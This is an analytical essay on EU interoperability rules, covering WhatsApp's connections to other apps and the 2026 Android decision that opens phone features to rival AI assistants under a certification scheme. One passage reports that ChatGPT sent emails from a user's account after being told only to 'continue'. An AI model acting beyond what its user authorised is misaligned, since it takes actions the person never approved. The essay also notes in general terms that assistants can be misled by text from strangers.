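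Suppose Ana wants to message Ben on WhatsApp from a smaller service. If the two services encrypt messages differently, something has to translate between them. A server can do this only by decrypting the message, so whoever runs the server can read it and the encryption is no longer end-to-end. *One Protocol to Rule Them All?* (Blessing and Anderson, 2023) describes two ways to avoid this. Both services can adopt the same encryption protocol, or software on the user's phone can translate. Translating on the phone preserves end-to-end encryption, but each service needs separate code for every other service it connects to, which creates more opportunities for mistakes.

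Ana's phone also needs Ben's public key, which anyone can use to lock a message that only Ben's phone can unlock. Ana's app has to get the key from a directory that Ben's provider runs. If that provider were dishonest, hacked or under legal pressure, it could supply its own key instead, read the message, lock it again with Ben's real key and send it on. This can happen within a single service too, but Ana and Ben now depend on the honesty and competence of two companies.

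Keys also change for innocent reasons, such as when Ben buys a new phone, so a new key does not prove an attack. Some providers are adopting key transparency, which opens their directories to outside audits. An audit can reveal a swapped key afterwards but cannot prevent the swap. Blessing and Anderson knew of no adequate proposal for proving to other providers that a changed key still belonged to the right person.

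Even with the correct key, Ana can be sure only that she is writing to a particular account. WhatsApp identifies people by phone number, while the Swiss service Threema gives them a random code and doesn't ask for a number. If a stranger with such a code tells Ben she is Ana, he has to check some other way, such as in person, and people rarely do. A gatekeeper could refuse to connect with services that don't verify their users' identities. That would make impersonation harder but also shut out dissidents, abuse survivors and others with good reasons to stay anonymous.

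Encryption also leaves metadata exposed, such as who wrote to whom and when. Servers need some of this to deliver messages, and providers use it to catch spammers whose messages they cannot read. WhatsApp bans nearly 100 million accounts a year for breaking its terms. Spam becomes harder to detect if Ana's provider shares little metadata with WhatsApp, but sharing a lot tells another company about her private life. Reporting abuse creates a similar problem. When a WhatsApp user reports a message, the app also sends WhatsApp the five messages before it in readable form. If Ana reported Ben from her own app, her provider might have to pass parts of their conversation to Meta.

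Blessing and Anderson nevertheless concluded that services could exchange encrypted messages, although this would need many new protocols and procedures. They thought the greatest difficulties were not technical. Competing companies would have to cooperate for years, and a vulnerability in one service would affect every service connected to it.

### How WhatsApp connects to other services now

Meta (2024) avoided the translation problem by requiring other services to use the Signal Protocol, on which WhatsApp's encryption is based, or to show that their own protocol offers the same guarantees. The outside app connects directly to WhatsApp's servers and presents a token, signed by its provider, to prove that the user owns the account. WhatsApp checks the signature, which makes it hard for an outsider to pose as one of that provider's users. But WhatsApp still has to trust the provider to identify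 its users correctly.

Meta says it cannot make its usual privacy promise for chats between WhatsApp and another app, because it doesn't control the other app and cannot guarantee what happens to a message there. That is a real limit, since encryption protects a message only until the recipient's app decrypts it. Meta also says it is essential to tell users how these chats differ from ordinary WhatsApp chats. The limit is a good reason to do that, but not to refuse the connection.

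The direct connection also determines who receives the metadata. Meta considered letting other providers place their own server between their users and WhatsApp. It warned that it would then lose technical signals that help it catch spam and scams, and that the extra server could leak information about who was talking to whom. Both concerns are reasonable. But the direct connection, while guarding against these risks, gives Meta more data about its competitors' customers, and WhatsApp states in a privacy notice that it shares information about them with other Meta companies.

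People on both sides have to turn the feature on. BirdyChat, one of the first two apps to connect, tells its users that their messages won't reach a WhatsApp contact until that person has changed a setting. In one-to-one chats, the WhatsApp user sees the sender's email address but not their phone number. WhatsApp also warns its users that "Spam and scams may be more common on third-party chats", SamMobile reported. These steps protect people who don't want contact with other services, but make those services much less useful, because each new contact has to be persuaded to turn the feature on.

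WhatsApp opened group chats with other apps on 4 December 2026, about 15 months after the DMA's deadline. Meta had said they would follow once its partners were ready. BirdyChat, now called Balsio, is so far the only app that supports them. It limits mixed groups to 20 people, and its users can receive voice notes from WhatsApp but not send them. Members can see one another's WhatsApp phone numbers and Balsio email addresses, even if they have never messaged each other directly, according to GeekRadar's *WhatsApp opens group chats to Balsio in Europe. Here’s what members share* (2026). Meta lets WhatsApp users choose who can add them to such groups.

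The prediction that encryption might not survive has so far been too pessimistic. Meta and Balsio say that their mixed chats are end-to-end encrypted. But the test is still small, because Meta has named only two partners, neither of them a major rival, according to Stan (2026) in *WhatsApp users in Europe can now join group chats from another app*. Stan and GeekRadar report no leaked messages or surge in spam, but they were describing a launch and did not measure abuse. With so few services connected, even a low count would be weak evidence of what would happen if a large rival joined.

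Refusing to connect can also leave people less secure. iPhone owners have long been able to text Android phones from Apple's messaging app, but without the end-to-end encryption that protects messages between iPhones. As Landis and colleagues point out, encrypting those texts would have protected Apple's customers but also removed a reason for Android users to buy an iPhone.

### Six objections to test against AI access

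The same six objections recur across these disputes, sometimes several in one sentence. Each predicts a different harm, so each needs different evidence.

| Objection | The harm it predicts | What the company should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot be trusted | Another company misuses the access or fails to protect it | A specific practice that an independent expert can check |
| More access gives attackers more ways in | A criminal exploits the new connection | An attack that the company's own product does not already make possible |
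| Data leaves the protected device | Private information ends up on servers that the owner cannot control | Which data leaves, and why the function cannot work with less |
| Users cannot judge what they consent to | People agree to something they don't understand | What users misunderstand, and why a clearer choice would not help |
| Encryption stops protecting | Someone besides the sender and recipient reads a message | Where the message becomes readable, and to whom |
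| The gatekeeper is blamed for others' faults | Customers hold the company responsible for a rival's mistake | Why telling them who is responsible would not be enough |

The objection about blame is often implicit. Apple says its privacy and security standards set it apart, so a leak through another company's watch could damage the reputation that helps sell iPhones. That would hurt Apple commercially but would not by itself endanger users. The objection becomes more serious if the gatekeeper has to repair the damage, for example by blocking a flood of spam from a service it doesn't run.

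Regulators sometimes impose a mandate despite serious objections. In 2017 the UK required its largest banks to build standard interfaces through which other companies could reach customers' data. Landis and colleagues report that the banks raised concerns about the engineering and the vetting, and that the authorities went ahead. Brazil's central bank itself built the infrastructure for Pix, a shared payment system, so the design did not depend on a company that stood to lose from competition. Some of the security concerns about Pix were resolved only after its launch, and others are still under discussion.

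How much one objection matters can also depend on the answer to another. If the phone checks a fingerprint and sends a banking app only the result, the bank's trustworthiness matters much less, because the bank never receives the fingerprint. But a watch that displays messages has to receive them, so its owner needs a reason to trust the maker and a real choice about which messages to send. A regulator should therefore ask whether a rival's product needs the data before asking whether the rival can be trusted with it.

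## How the July 2026 Android decision treated the objections

Asking whether a rival's product needs the data settles fewer objections about assistants than about watches, because an assistant may need to read and press almost anything its owner can. The Commission had to deal with this problem in its Android proceedings, the first to apply Article 6(7) to AI services.

The European Commission opened the proceedings on 27 January 2026 and published draft measures on 27 April, giving outsiders until 13 May to comment. The consultation notice, *DMA.100220* (European Commission, 2026), asked whether the measures would work, whether anything was missing, how easily rivals could use them and whether the timetable was realistic. None of these questions was about security, but Google and Apple both raised it. Crofts (2026), in *Google flags security, innovation risks in EU’s AI interoperability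 case*, pointed out that Google was now defending an open system with the kind of security arguments Apple had long used to defend a closed one.

The final decision came on 16 July. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), described "robust safeguards" for privacy, security and device integrity. The main one is a certification scheme for some of the 11 features that the decision opens.

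### One request and the features it needs

Suppose Marta is cooking, and her phone is across the kitchen with its screen off. She says the wake word for a rival assistant, then asks it to order the missing ingredients for Friday's lasagne and tell Jonas to come at eight.

The two invocation features are always-on hotword detection and holding down the home button. Always-on hotword detection lets a phone with the necessary chip listen for a wake word even in standby or battery-saving mode. If Marta had been holding the phone with the recipe open, she could have held down the home button instead, and the assistant would have received information about what was on the screen.

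For context, the assistant then searches the data that apps store on the phone, and finds the recipe in one app and Friday's dinner in another. Google's services already search such data in one place, through a system called AppSearch. Rivals will get the same kind of centralised access, but only to data that both the app's developer and Marta have chosen to share. Marta can also point the camera at an open cupboard to show the assistant that there is no pasta. The European Commission calls the live stream from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers "ambient data". The third context feature, context-aware intelligence, lets an assistant make suggestions unprompted. If Jonas writes that he has stopped eating meat, the assistant could detect his message on the screen and suggest a different recipe.

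The assistant then writes to Jonas using a ready-made function that the messaging app offers to assistants, such as "send a message". This is structured on-device integration, and it includes eight of Google's own apps, including Gmail and Calendar. If the supermarket's app offers no such function, the assistant can use screen automation to tap through the app while Marta keeps cooking. System integration lets the assistant change the phone's settings, for instance to turn on do-not-disturb mode during dinner.

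The last group provides the computing resources. Background execution lets the assistant continue the order while the screen is off. The assistant can use Google's models already on the phone, for example to recognise speech, or install its own and run them under the same conditions as Google's.

Wolters Kluwer's *All for One and One for None*, an analysis of the April draft, argued that covering every stage makes it harder for Google to comply at one stage while blocking competition at another. If the assistant could find the recipe but not use the supermarket's app, Marta would have to place the order herself. But an assistant that can both read private messages and operate other apps can also do more damage than one that can do only one of these.

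The Commission did not treat all 11 features as equally dangerous. Google may limit five of them to services that meet set conditions.

| Group | Features without certification | Restricted features |
|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Home button; wake word | None |
| Context | Ambient data | Centralised access to apps' data; context-aware intelligence |
| Actions | None | Structured on-device integration; screen automation; system integration |
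| Resources | Google's on-device models; the rival's own on-device models; background execution | None |

Apple had objected to three of these groups in May, warning that wake words could lead to unauthorised or accidental recording and that access to data and actions in apps carried privacy and security risks. The Commission allowed certification for all the action features and for two of the three context features, but not for wake words. A phone can mishear Gemini's wake word too, so the extra risk comes from having more phrases to mishear. That risk is greatest when several assistants listen at once, which Google has an extra year to make possible.

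### What changed between April and July

| Subject | April draft | July decision |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the most sensitive features | Any app, with vetting only in Google's own store | Google may require certification for five features |
| Proactive suggestions | Any app could contribute to them and display them | No separate duty, but rivals can build their own |
| Technical means | Often an interface that Google had to open | More often a result that Google has to achieve |
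| Deadlines | Early 2027 | 1 August 2027; 1 August 2028 for several wake words at once |
| Google's progress reports | Public versions of all five kinds when due | A public version of one kind when due, the others if the Commission asks |

Wolters Kluwer counted 13 features in the draft and 12 in the decision, while the European Commission lists 11. The difference is probably only in presentation. The draft listed integration with Google's own services separately, and the Commission now includes access to Google's apps under structured integration.

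The change from requiring interfaces to requiring results affects both security and competition. For wake words, the draft required Google to create or open an API through which developers could enrol a sound model, which recognises the chosen phrase. The final text requires only that developers be able to enrol one, so Google can choose the safest way to allow this. But as Wolters Kluwer points out, outsiders can test a documented API by calling it and comparing the result with the documentation. Without one, the Commission may have to test whether a rival's assistant works as well as Gemini.

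### How certification works

Google writes the conditions for the five restricted features. It must keep them objective and non-discriminatory, and it may not add commercial requirements. For example, it could not charge a rival a share of the rival's subscription income in exchange for a certificate.

According to Wolters Kluwer, the conditions can require an assistant to have "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it interpret and act on what a user wants, and to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". They can also require its developer to keep up with newly discovered AI vulnerabilities and have a process for monitoring the assistant's resilience. Services that don't use AI can apply for the restricted features through a separate process.

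The condition about reasoning has little obvious connection to security. An assistant that can perform only a few fixed tasks may well be safer than a more capable one. The condition might stop ordinary apps from calling themselves assistants to get these powers, but Google should not be able to claim that refusing an app on this ground protects against attack.

Hardening is clearly relevant, but "adequately" is vague. Kleidermacher and Liderman say that the European standards body ETSI published its baseline for AI security only in December 2025, and that it does not yet cover threats specific to agents. They conclude that Google needs to keep control of certification. Wolters Kluwer draws nearly the opposite conclusion, because the Commission will find it hard to supervise Google without a testable measure. It would ease both concerns if the terms named the attacks an assistant must withstand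 and Google published how Gemini performs against them.

Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027, so that the Commission and third parties can comment, and final terms by 1 May. It must accept applications from that day, and each must be assessed within four weeks. The features must arrive with Android 18, by 1 August 2027. A company that applies on the first day should have an answer by the end of May, about two months before the features are due. Android 19, due by 1 August 2028, must let several assistants listen for their wake words at the same time.

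The four-week limit stops Google from holding up a rival indefinitely. It also leaves limited time to investigate a complicated assistant, although a certifier that finds a serious flaw can refuse the application, and the developer can fix the flaw and apply again. A greater difficulty is that an assistant can change after it passes. Its provider can replace the model on its servers without changing anything on Marta's phone, so a test done in May might be a poor guide to how the assistant behaves in October. The condition on continued monitoring may therefore matter more than the initial assessment.

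Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant from the restricted features if it has a "consistent body of evidence" that the assistant has engaged in practices that can cause immediate harm to users. Wolters Kluwer objects that the measures don't define how strong this evidence must be, and that Google's existing system for disabling Android apps, Play Protect, has a record of false positives. A small provider could lose many of its customers after a mistaken suspension. But if an assistant is sending people's emails to criminals, waiting for a full investigation would be worse. A regulator could reasonably accept a quick suspension on limited evidence if Google must support it with better evidence soon afterwards.

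The wording fits misconduct better than an unexploited weakness. If a researcher finds a dangerous flaw in an assistant, its provider may not have engaged in any harmful practice. Google would then probably have to revoke the certificate on the ground that the assistant no longer meets the conditions.

### Google's complaints, checked against the measures

Kleidermacher and Liderman welcomed certification in their August 2026 post but argued that exceptions undermine it. Three of their complaints concern what the decision permits, so readers can compare them with other accounts of the measures.

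**Microphone, camera and screen data.** The two executives object that Google must make ambient data available to any app without certification. They are right that ambient data is not one of the five restricted features. They also call this "continuous, hidden background access", but "hidden" is doubtful. The European Commission says rivals get ambient data under the same user consent and awareness conditions as Google. If Gemini has to show that the microphone is on, Google can require a rival's assistant to show it too.

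Even so, the exemption is hard to explain, and Google's objection to it is the strongest of its complaints about the decision. Google may require certification for context-aware intelligence, which also uses screen contents and sensor data. An uncertified app with a live view of the screen could see Marta's bank balance and private messages whenever she opened them, and might send them to a server. The app could not use the restricted features to act on what it saw, but that does not seem to explain the exemption, because the Commission also restricted centralised access to apps' data, which involves only reading.

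Kleidermacher and Liderman say that Google must let users bypass certification and grant restricted features, including screen automation, to any app. The European Commission does not describe a bypass in its explanation of the decision, but it says that users "will always be able to explicitly consent to access for any of the features". That is consistent with Google's account, though it could refer only to the consent that a certified assistant needs.

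If there is a bypass, scammers will try to use it. A caller pretending to be from Marta's bank could tell her to install an "assistant" and turn off the check. The app could then operate her other apps in a window she isn't watching. A bypass would also have legitimate uses, such as testing an unfinished assistant or running one that Google had wrongly refused. The decision forbids "unnecessarily cumbersome settings", which leaves room for necessary ones. A one-day waiting period, for example, would make it much harder for a scammer to complete the scam during one phone call.

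**Outside certifiers.** Under the decision, an app can also get certified by a trusted certification authority, an independent body that assesses whether the app meets the conditions. Kleidermacher and Liderman complain that apps could get access this way "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers". They want Google to have the final say over approval, suspension and revocation.

The European Commission says only that independent third parties will certify apps "along with Google". Wolters Kluwer describes a scheme that gives Google much more control. In its account, Google approves the outside certifiers, can revoke any certification, appoints the body that hears appeals, and can suspend an assistant.

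These accounts are compatible if Google chooses the certifiers but cannot veto an individual assistant before the certifiers admit it. The complaint would then be about the lack of a veto, and "without any oversight" would be an exaggeration. There is a good reason to withhold a veto, because if Google could reject any assistant that an outside certifier had approved, certification would give rivals little protection against a competitor's decision.

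Google has information that an outside laboratory lacks, such as signs of an attack spreading across many Android phones. It could share relevant warnings with the certifiers and use its powers of suspension during an attack, and it doesn't need a veto over every application to do either.

The rest of the post is long but provides limited evidence about the decision. It cites an estimate that scams cost people $442 billion in one year, and a survey in which 44% of users encountered a mobile scam every day. Those figures show that scammers are a serious problem, but not how much rival assistants would add to it. Several expert statements also predate the final measures. David Rogers, head of the security company Copper Horse, called the Commission's proposals "dangerous for the security of every citizen of this world", but he was describing the draft, which had no certification scheme of this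 kind.

Twelve experts signed in support of Google's call to consult cybersecurity professionals. Several work for companies that test or certify products, including DEKRA, Applus+ Laboratories, SGS and TrustCB. These companies know the subject well, but they could earn money from assessing assistants. The experts do not necessarily endorse every complaint in the post, and giving Google the final say it wants would reduce the influence of outside certifiers. Jose Ruiz of Applus+ said in his statement that achieving both competition and cybersecurity was "not only possible, but essential".

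In the post, Kleidermacher and Liderman also write that Android phone makers already offer deeply integrated AI from outside developers that they have vetted. This helps Google's rivals, because it suggests Google thinks at least some outsiders can have deep access without making Android unsafe. A regulator should ask what those developers had to prove. If Google requires much more for certification, it should have to explain the difference.

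### The opposite criticism

According to Wolters Kluwer, the decision gives Google too much control. The five restricted features are almost exactly those that make a rival assistant worth using. Without them, Marta's assistant could still hear her request, but it could not search across her apps for the recipe or place the order. Google, which wants her to use Gemini, would set the conditions for using these features and might also decide whether an application meets them.

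The analysis contrasts this with the Apple decision and argues that the conditions on a developer's practices bring back the question of trust. Asking whether a company "remains abreast of emerging AI-based vulnerabilities" could become a way to favour large, familiar companies. But an assessor can check many of these practices, such as how quickly the developer fixed the last serious flaw reported to it. The condition depends on trust alone only if Google can refuse an assistant without citing evidence of this kind.

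The decision also places meaningful limits on Google, which must consult on the terms, meet the deadline for each application and accept certificates from outside bodies. If users really can bypass certification, as Google complains, a refused assistant would not be completely shut out, although few ordinary customers would go to that trouble. This weakens the argument that certification gives Google full control over rivals. Google's complaint about oversight is also weaker because it has control over the certifiers.

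The Android decision is weaker on appeals, because an assistant's provider may have to challenge Google's decision before a body that Google appointed. This could work if the body's members are independent and have to give reasons, but neither condition should depend on Google's goodwill.

Wolters Kluwer is also concerned about who will notice if Google misuses the scheme. It uses political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz's distinction between "police patrol" oversight, in which a regulator looks for violations itself, and "fire alarm" oversight, which relies on affected people to report them. Publishing all of Google's progress reports would have helped rivals report problems. Under the final text, they automatically get only the report on each finished feature, when a poor design may be hard to change. The Commission can ask for public versions of the earlier reports, which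 would take it little effort.

### Whether AI assistants are a special case

The Android decision includes certification, which the Apple decision on watches and headphones did not. This looks like an admission by the Commission that AI is different, as Wolters Kluwer suspects, and there are good reasons for that view. A watch mostly receives what the phone sends it, whereas an assistant may act in many apps and can be influenced by text from a stranger.

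But the scheme does not strictly separate AI services from other services. An AI service can use six of the 11 features without a certificate, while a service without AI must still go through a separate process for the other five. The Commission seems to have focused mainly on what a feature lets an outsider do. Screen automation is powerful whether an AI model or an ordinary program decides where to tap, although the AI model may be easier to mislead.

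A second decision from the same day also suggests that the Commission's approach has changed, and not only for AI assistants. It requires Google to share anonymised search data with other search engines, including AI chatbots that offer search. The Commission says Google may first assess whether sharing the data with a specific company poses serious cybersecurity and data protection risks. This shows that the Commission will sometimes let a gatekeeper examine an individual recipient, even one that gets no control over anyone's phone. However, the duty to share search data comes from a different article of the DMA, so the decision does not settle what "integrity" means in Article 6(7).

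The Android decision binds only Google, but other gatekeepers will probably cite it. If Apple has to open similar features to rival assistants, it can argue that the Commission has already accepted certification for them. Apple would find it harder to use the decision to justify certifying headphones that only need to pair with an iPhone. A gatekeeper that relies on the Android scheme should also have to accept its limits, including the deadline and the outside certifiers.

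### What Google has done since, and what is due next

Digital Policy Alert records only one later step, Google's court challenge. Google still has to prepare the certification terms in the meantime.

Google could also respond by offering less in Europe. Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), a post on an American technology blog, describes a scenario in which Google removes the system-level version of Gemini from Android in the EU, or severely restricts it. Gemini would then have only the privileges of an ordinary app. The August post announces no such plan. Withdrawal would let rivals compete on more equal terms and avoid the risks of opening the features, but Marta would have no assistant that could order her groceries in this way.

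The blog also predicts that new system-level AI features will reach the EU late or never, because Google will have to prepare them for rivals too. The decision requires Google to make any new function of the 11 features available to third parties at the same time as to its own services. That could delay some launches, but it also gives Google a reason to design secure access for third parties from the start, since it can no longer release a function for Gemini alone and add access for rivals later.

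The draft terms due on 1 February 2027 will show what Google thinks "adequately hardened" means. Rivals and independent security researchers will then have at most three months to challenge a condition before Google must publish the final version.

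## Testing the objections about untrusted providers, wide permissions and consent

Some objections to rival assistants have little to do with AI. Any program that could listen to a room, read the screen and operate other apps would be dangerous if an untrustworthy party controlled it. Apple made this case most forcefully in May 2026, in its comments on the April draft for Android. The Commission has since added certification for five features, but any app will still be able to access live sound and screen contents, which also worried Apple.

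### What sandboxing and least privilege protect

Sandboxing keeps each app in its own compartment, so malware in a recipe app should not reach Marta's messages or banking app. Under a related principle, least privilege, a program gets only the data and powers its task requires. A torch app, for example, needs access to the light but not to her contacts.

An assistant confined to its sandbox could answer Marta's questions, but it couldn't find her recipe or write to Jonas. To do that, it needs data from other apps, the contents of the screen, sound from the microphone, and the ability to appear on top of the app she is using. Apple argues that these permissions break the isolation between apps, so one compromised app could reach across the whole phone. That is true, but it also applies to Gemini, which already has them. Google therefore has reason to be careful about which programs get these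 permissions, but not to reserve them for its own.

Google has a better argument in least privilege, the principle that a program should get only the access its purpose requires. Apple's example is a simple game that asks for continuous access to the microphone. Bologa (2026), in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door*, reports that Google asked to restrict the six features that need no certificate. The Commission refused, reasoning that rivals need only the access that Google's own services have, but left Google free to ask again. That reasoning explains how much access a rival should get, but not why a game should get it.

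Under least privilege, a general assistant's access has to change with the task. Marta's assistant needs her calendar while it arranges dinner, but not while it translates a menu. Bologa suggests testing whether such limits hold by asking an assistant to rearrange a meeting after the user has revoked its permission to read the calendar. Google's own assistant would face the same tests. So the objection to wide permissions supports limits on what an assistant can access and for how long. It could also justify denying a feature to an app that has no use for it, but not to an assistant that plainly needs it.

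### The microphone and accidental wake-ups

A phone has to process sound all the time to catch a wake word. A low-power chip compares the sound with a small model of the phrase, and the phone starts its more powerful processing only after a match. Apple objected that the April draft let the outside app decide whether a match had really occurred and when to stop recording.

Some companies have deliberately abused microphones. Apple cites a 2016 warning from the US Federal Trade Commission to Android developers about code that listened for inaudible signals in television adverts to log what people watched. It also cites a 2017 Burger King commercial that said "OK Google" to make viewers' speakers talk about a burger. This worked because everyone with a Google speaker used the same phrase. User-chosen wake words, which Apple also opposed, would be harder for advertisers to exploit.

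Apple relies on *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* by Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) for evidence of accidental recording. They put 11 smart speakers from eight makers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker, and played 13 days' worth of television, news and recorded speech. Light sensors on the speakers' indicator lamps registered each activation. The researchers played everything twice, replayed each suspicious passage ten times, and had two people check that nobody had said the wake word or a related word.

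| Wake word | Maker | Accidental activations |
|---|---|---|
| Hey Siri | Apple | 8 |
| OK Google or Hey Google | Google | 16 |
| Echo | Amazon | 43 |
| Amazon | Amazon | 57 |
| Computer | Amazon | 77 |
| Alexa | Amazon | 99 |
| Cortana or Hey Cortana | Microsoft | 197 |

Most of the mistakes involved similar sounds, such as "a city" for "Hey Siri" and "OK, cool" for "OK Google". The main makers also checked each match on their servers. An Amazon speaker typically uploaded only a second or two of sound if the server rejected the match, but could upload ten seconds or more if the server made the same mistake. For some wake words, the servers accepted about half of the accidental activations, while Microsoft's accepted only 8 of 197.

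Schönherr and colleagues tested speakers in a chamber rather than phones in pockets, and they did not use the setting that recognises an owner's voice. They also warned that the results could change whenever a maker updated its software. Dubois and colleagues played 134 hours of television shows to smart speakers, and Schönherr and colleagues say those results confirm their own. But both studies are from 2020, so their counts are a poor guide to how often a phone would wake by mistake today.

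The differences between wake words are probably more durable, and they don't favour gatekeepers as a group. Among the speakers listening for English phrases, Apple's made the fewest mistakes and Microsoft's made about 25 times as many. Google could test each rival's wake word in much the same way and set a maximum error rate, as long as Gemini had to meet it too. Schönherr and colleagues recommend two-word phrases, which Google could also check easily.

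Nibeaudeau (2026), who develops the Android app for Home Assistant, argues in *A big win for Android interoperability* that Google had no grounds for its restrictions, especially on wake words, except to give itself an advantage. That goes too far, because a badly made wake word can make the assistant record people who never spoke to it. But the study gives Google no reason to refuse a wake word that works as well as its own.

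### Reading the screen and drawing over it

Suppose Marta has her bank's app open when she holds down the home button to ask an assistant about a payment. The assistant receives information about what is on the screen and appears on top of the bank's app. In what security specialists call an overlay attack, a malicious assistant could copy the bank's design, display a false login page, and record the password she types.

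Overlay attacks, in which malware draws a fake screen over another app, are real and common. Apple cites a 2022 banking trojan, malware posing as a legitimate app, that imitated the screens of more than 1,000 banking apps. Three other trojans used overlays on Android phones in 2024 and 2025. iPhones don't let apps draw over one another. Android does, but generally only with the user's explicit permission. It also ignores touches that pass through an untrusted overlay and lets apps block overlays on their own screens.

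The DMA did not enable these attacks. The criminals had to persuade people to install a harmful app and often to grant it special powers, and they will still have to do so after August 2027. However, people may be less suspicious of such requests once legitimate assistants make them too. Google is not allowed to require certification for apps that use the home button, so it can't rely on checking each one in advance.

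Google can keep its existing protections if they also apply to Gemini. A bank could then stop every assistant from covering its login page. The operating system could also draw a border showing the assistant's name around its window, in a part of the screen that no app can change. Measures like these would block the attack and leave the assistant useful, so the overlay objection supports setting a condition on access rather than refusing it.

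Much the same applies to spying on the screen. Apple describes a trojan called SharkBot, which abused an Android accessibility interface to read other apps, intercept login codes and start bank transfers. Evidently Android already gives some outside programs deep access for good reasons, and criminals have exploited it. That is a reason to control the new access more carefully than the old, but it also weakens any claim that Android was closed to outside programs before the Commission intervened.

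### What a list of apps gives away

The apps on a phone can reveal a lot about its owner. If Marta has apps for managing diabetes, finding a church and comparing mortgages, a stranger could make good guesses about her health, religion and finances. Apple also warns that a list of installed apps is "as unique as a fingerprint".

*On the Unicity of Smartphone Applications* (Achara, Acs and Castelluccia, 2015) analyses data from 54,893 Android users of a research app that recorded which other apps were running over seven months in 2013. Each user's list contained all the apps recorded on their phone, except system apps. About 99% of the lists were unique. Two apps from a list were enough to single out its owner about 75% of the time, and four apps about 95% of the time.

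But Android had around a billion users by then, and lists that are unique among 55,000 people may not be unique among a billion. The researchers tried to estimate how uniqueness would change in a larger group. When they tested their method on phone-location data, a sample of about 50,000 people was too small for an accurate prediction. They concluded that their app data might also be too limited.

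Later work suggests that a tracker doesn't need the full list of apps. *Near-Optimal Fingerprinting with Constraints* (2016) describes an attack that checks only for well-chosen apps. The resulting identifier survives even if the owner deletes and reinstalls one of them. *Temporal Limits of Privacy in Human Behavior* (2018) examines how people use apps rather than which ones they have. It cites an earlier finding that 99.4% of smartphone users have unique patterns of use, and shows that a few data points can identify someone.

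A unique list of apps identifies someone only when it is matched with another record, such as an advertiser's. A company whose assistant requires an account already knows who its customers are, so the list matters more for what it reveals about them. Achara and colleagues cite research that used people's apps to predict their religion, their relationship status and whether they had small children. They also point out that Android apps could at the time read the whole list without any permission, so Google did not always treat it as secret.

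An assistant needs to know which app can order groceries, but it doesn't need to know that the user has a church app. The operating system could name the apps that can do a task without sharing the full list of installed apps. This would achieve little if the assistant could read the icons on the home screen, so Google would have to limit access to both the list and the screen. The studies support those limits, but they don't support withholding all information about other apps, since the assistant would then be unable to act in them.

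### Whether an assistant undoes encryption

Apple says opening the phone would make even encryption ineffective, because encryption cannot protect data from a program that can already read it. This is correct. Once Marta's phone has decrypted a message from Jonas for display, any assistant that can see her screen can read it, just as a watch can read a notification. One of the trojans Apple cites obtained messages from WhatsApp, Telegram and Signal without breaking their encryption.

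Gemini also reads messages after they are decrypted, so the encryption objection gives Google no reason to refuse a rival unless the rival wants access that Gemini doesn't have, such as the messaging app's keys. The objection is stronger when a messaging service makes it against all assistants. Jonas may have chosen an encrypted app so that only Marta could read his messages, and he can't see whether she uses an assistant. Under the Android decision, a messaging app can keep its stored data out of the centralised system, but an assistant might still read an open conversation from the screen unless the app can block that too.

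Where the assistant processes Jonas's message matters more than the encryption. The message may go no further if the assistant works on the phone, but if it sends the message to a server, the company that runs the server may be able to read it. Apple complained that the draft expressly allowed apps to send such data to the cloud, which would make theft hard to distinguish from normal use.

However, a ban on sending data to servers would be hard to justify. Bruegel explains that running AI on the phone requires more capable hardware, and makers of cheaper phones often rely on the cloud. Apple itself suggests that Gemini's links with some of Google's apps may run entirely in the cloud. Google could reasonably require a rival to send only what a request needs, and to say where the data goes and when it will be deleted. An independent laboratory could check much of this by recording the assistant's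 traffic. Bologa points out that a rival might even collect less data than Google, or process it on the phone.

### What people agree to when they tap "allow"

Consent works best when someone can see what will happen. If an assistant shows Marta a message and asks whether to send it to Jonas, she can judge that quite well. But a standing permission to read her screen lasts until she withdraws it, so in granting it she also has to decide about messages that nobody has written yet.

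Research gives little reason for confidence in permission prompts. Apple cites a survey by Yuhao Wu and colleagues in which 205 people decided what data an AI agent could use. None granted appropriate permissions for every type of data, and 90% granted too much. When the agent wrongly claimed to need certain data, 78.2% agreed to share it. In another survey that Apple cites, Viktorija Paneva and colleagues showed 120 people permission requests from 23 augmented-reality apps, and participants confused access to the camera with access to their photos.

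Surveys like these can't show exactly how people would choose on their own phones. But the finding about false claims matters because the April draft let developers explain their use of data in their own words and ask for consent inside their own apps. If most people believe whatever they read in the request, the company that wants the data should not write it alone. Google could supply standard wording and require the developer to fill in the facts.

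Google's own prompts need checking as well. Bruegel warns that platforms have used burdensome permissions and warnings to defeat users' choices, and cites Google's conduct around app stores. Apple says that recurring reminders are necessary because people forget what they have allowed. The draft prohibited only "unnecessary" reminders. A monthly reminder that an assistant can read the screen would seem reasonable if Gemini's users got it too, but a daily warning shown only to users of rival assistants would mainly drive them back to Gemini.

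Even a well-written permission prompt cannot make an assistant stay within its limits. Bologa mentions a researcher who reported in *Nature* that ChatGPT had sent emails from their account after they told it only to "continue". Marta also cannot learn from a prompt whether a company keeps her data secure. She may understand why an assistant needs to hear a conversation but have no way to judge what happens to the recording.

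So users' difficulty with consent is a good argument against relying on consent alone. It supports independent checks, clear wording and permissions that expire, but not refusing rivals, because Marta is no better at judging a standing permission for Gemini than one for a rival. It also counts against one part of the Android decision. Google had complained that users could opt out of certification for a particular service on their own device, and Bologa confirms that they can. Someone who opts out replaces an expert's assessment with their own, so this choice needs more protection than an ordinary permission.

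### Whether rivals deserve less trust than the gatekeeper

Apple and Google say app developers have less incentive than they do to protect users. In support, Apple cites a Mozilla study that found discrepancies between privacy labels and privacy policies in about 80% of the popular Google Play apps it examined. Another study found inconsistencies in 60% of about 100,000 apps listed on Google's and Apple's stores.

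But the two gatekeepers run the stores that carried those apps, so their incentives had not been enough to get the labels right. Google also earns most of its money from advertising, which gives it a motive to learn about people. Apple criticises Meta because human contractors saw private footage from Meta's smart glasses. But Schönherr and colleagues cite press reports from 2019 revealing that people working for makers of voice assistants, including Apple and Google, were listening to customers' recordings.

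Nobody outside a company can verify its incentives, but an assessor can compare its privacy label with the data its app sends and ask who has access to recordings. The objection about untrusted providers justifies making these checks and refusing a company that fails them.

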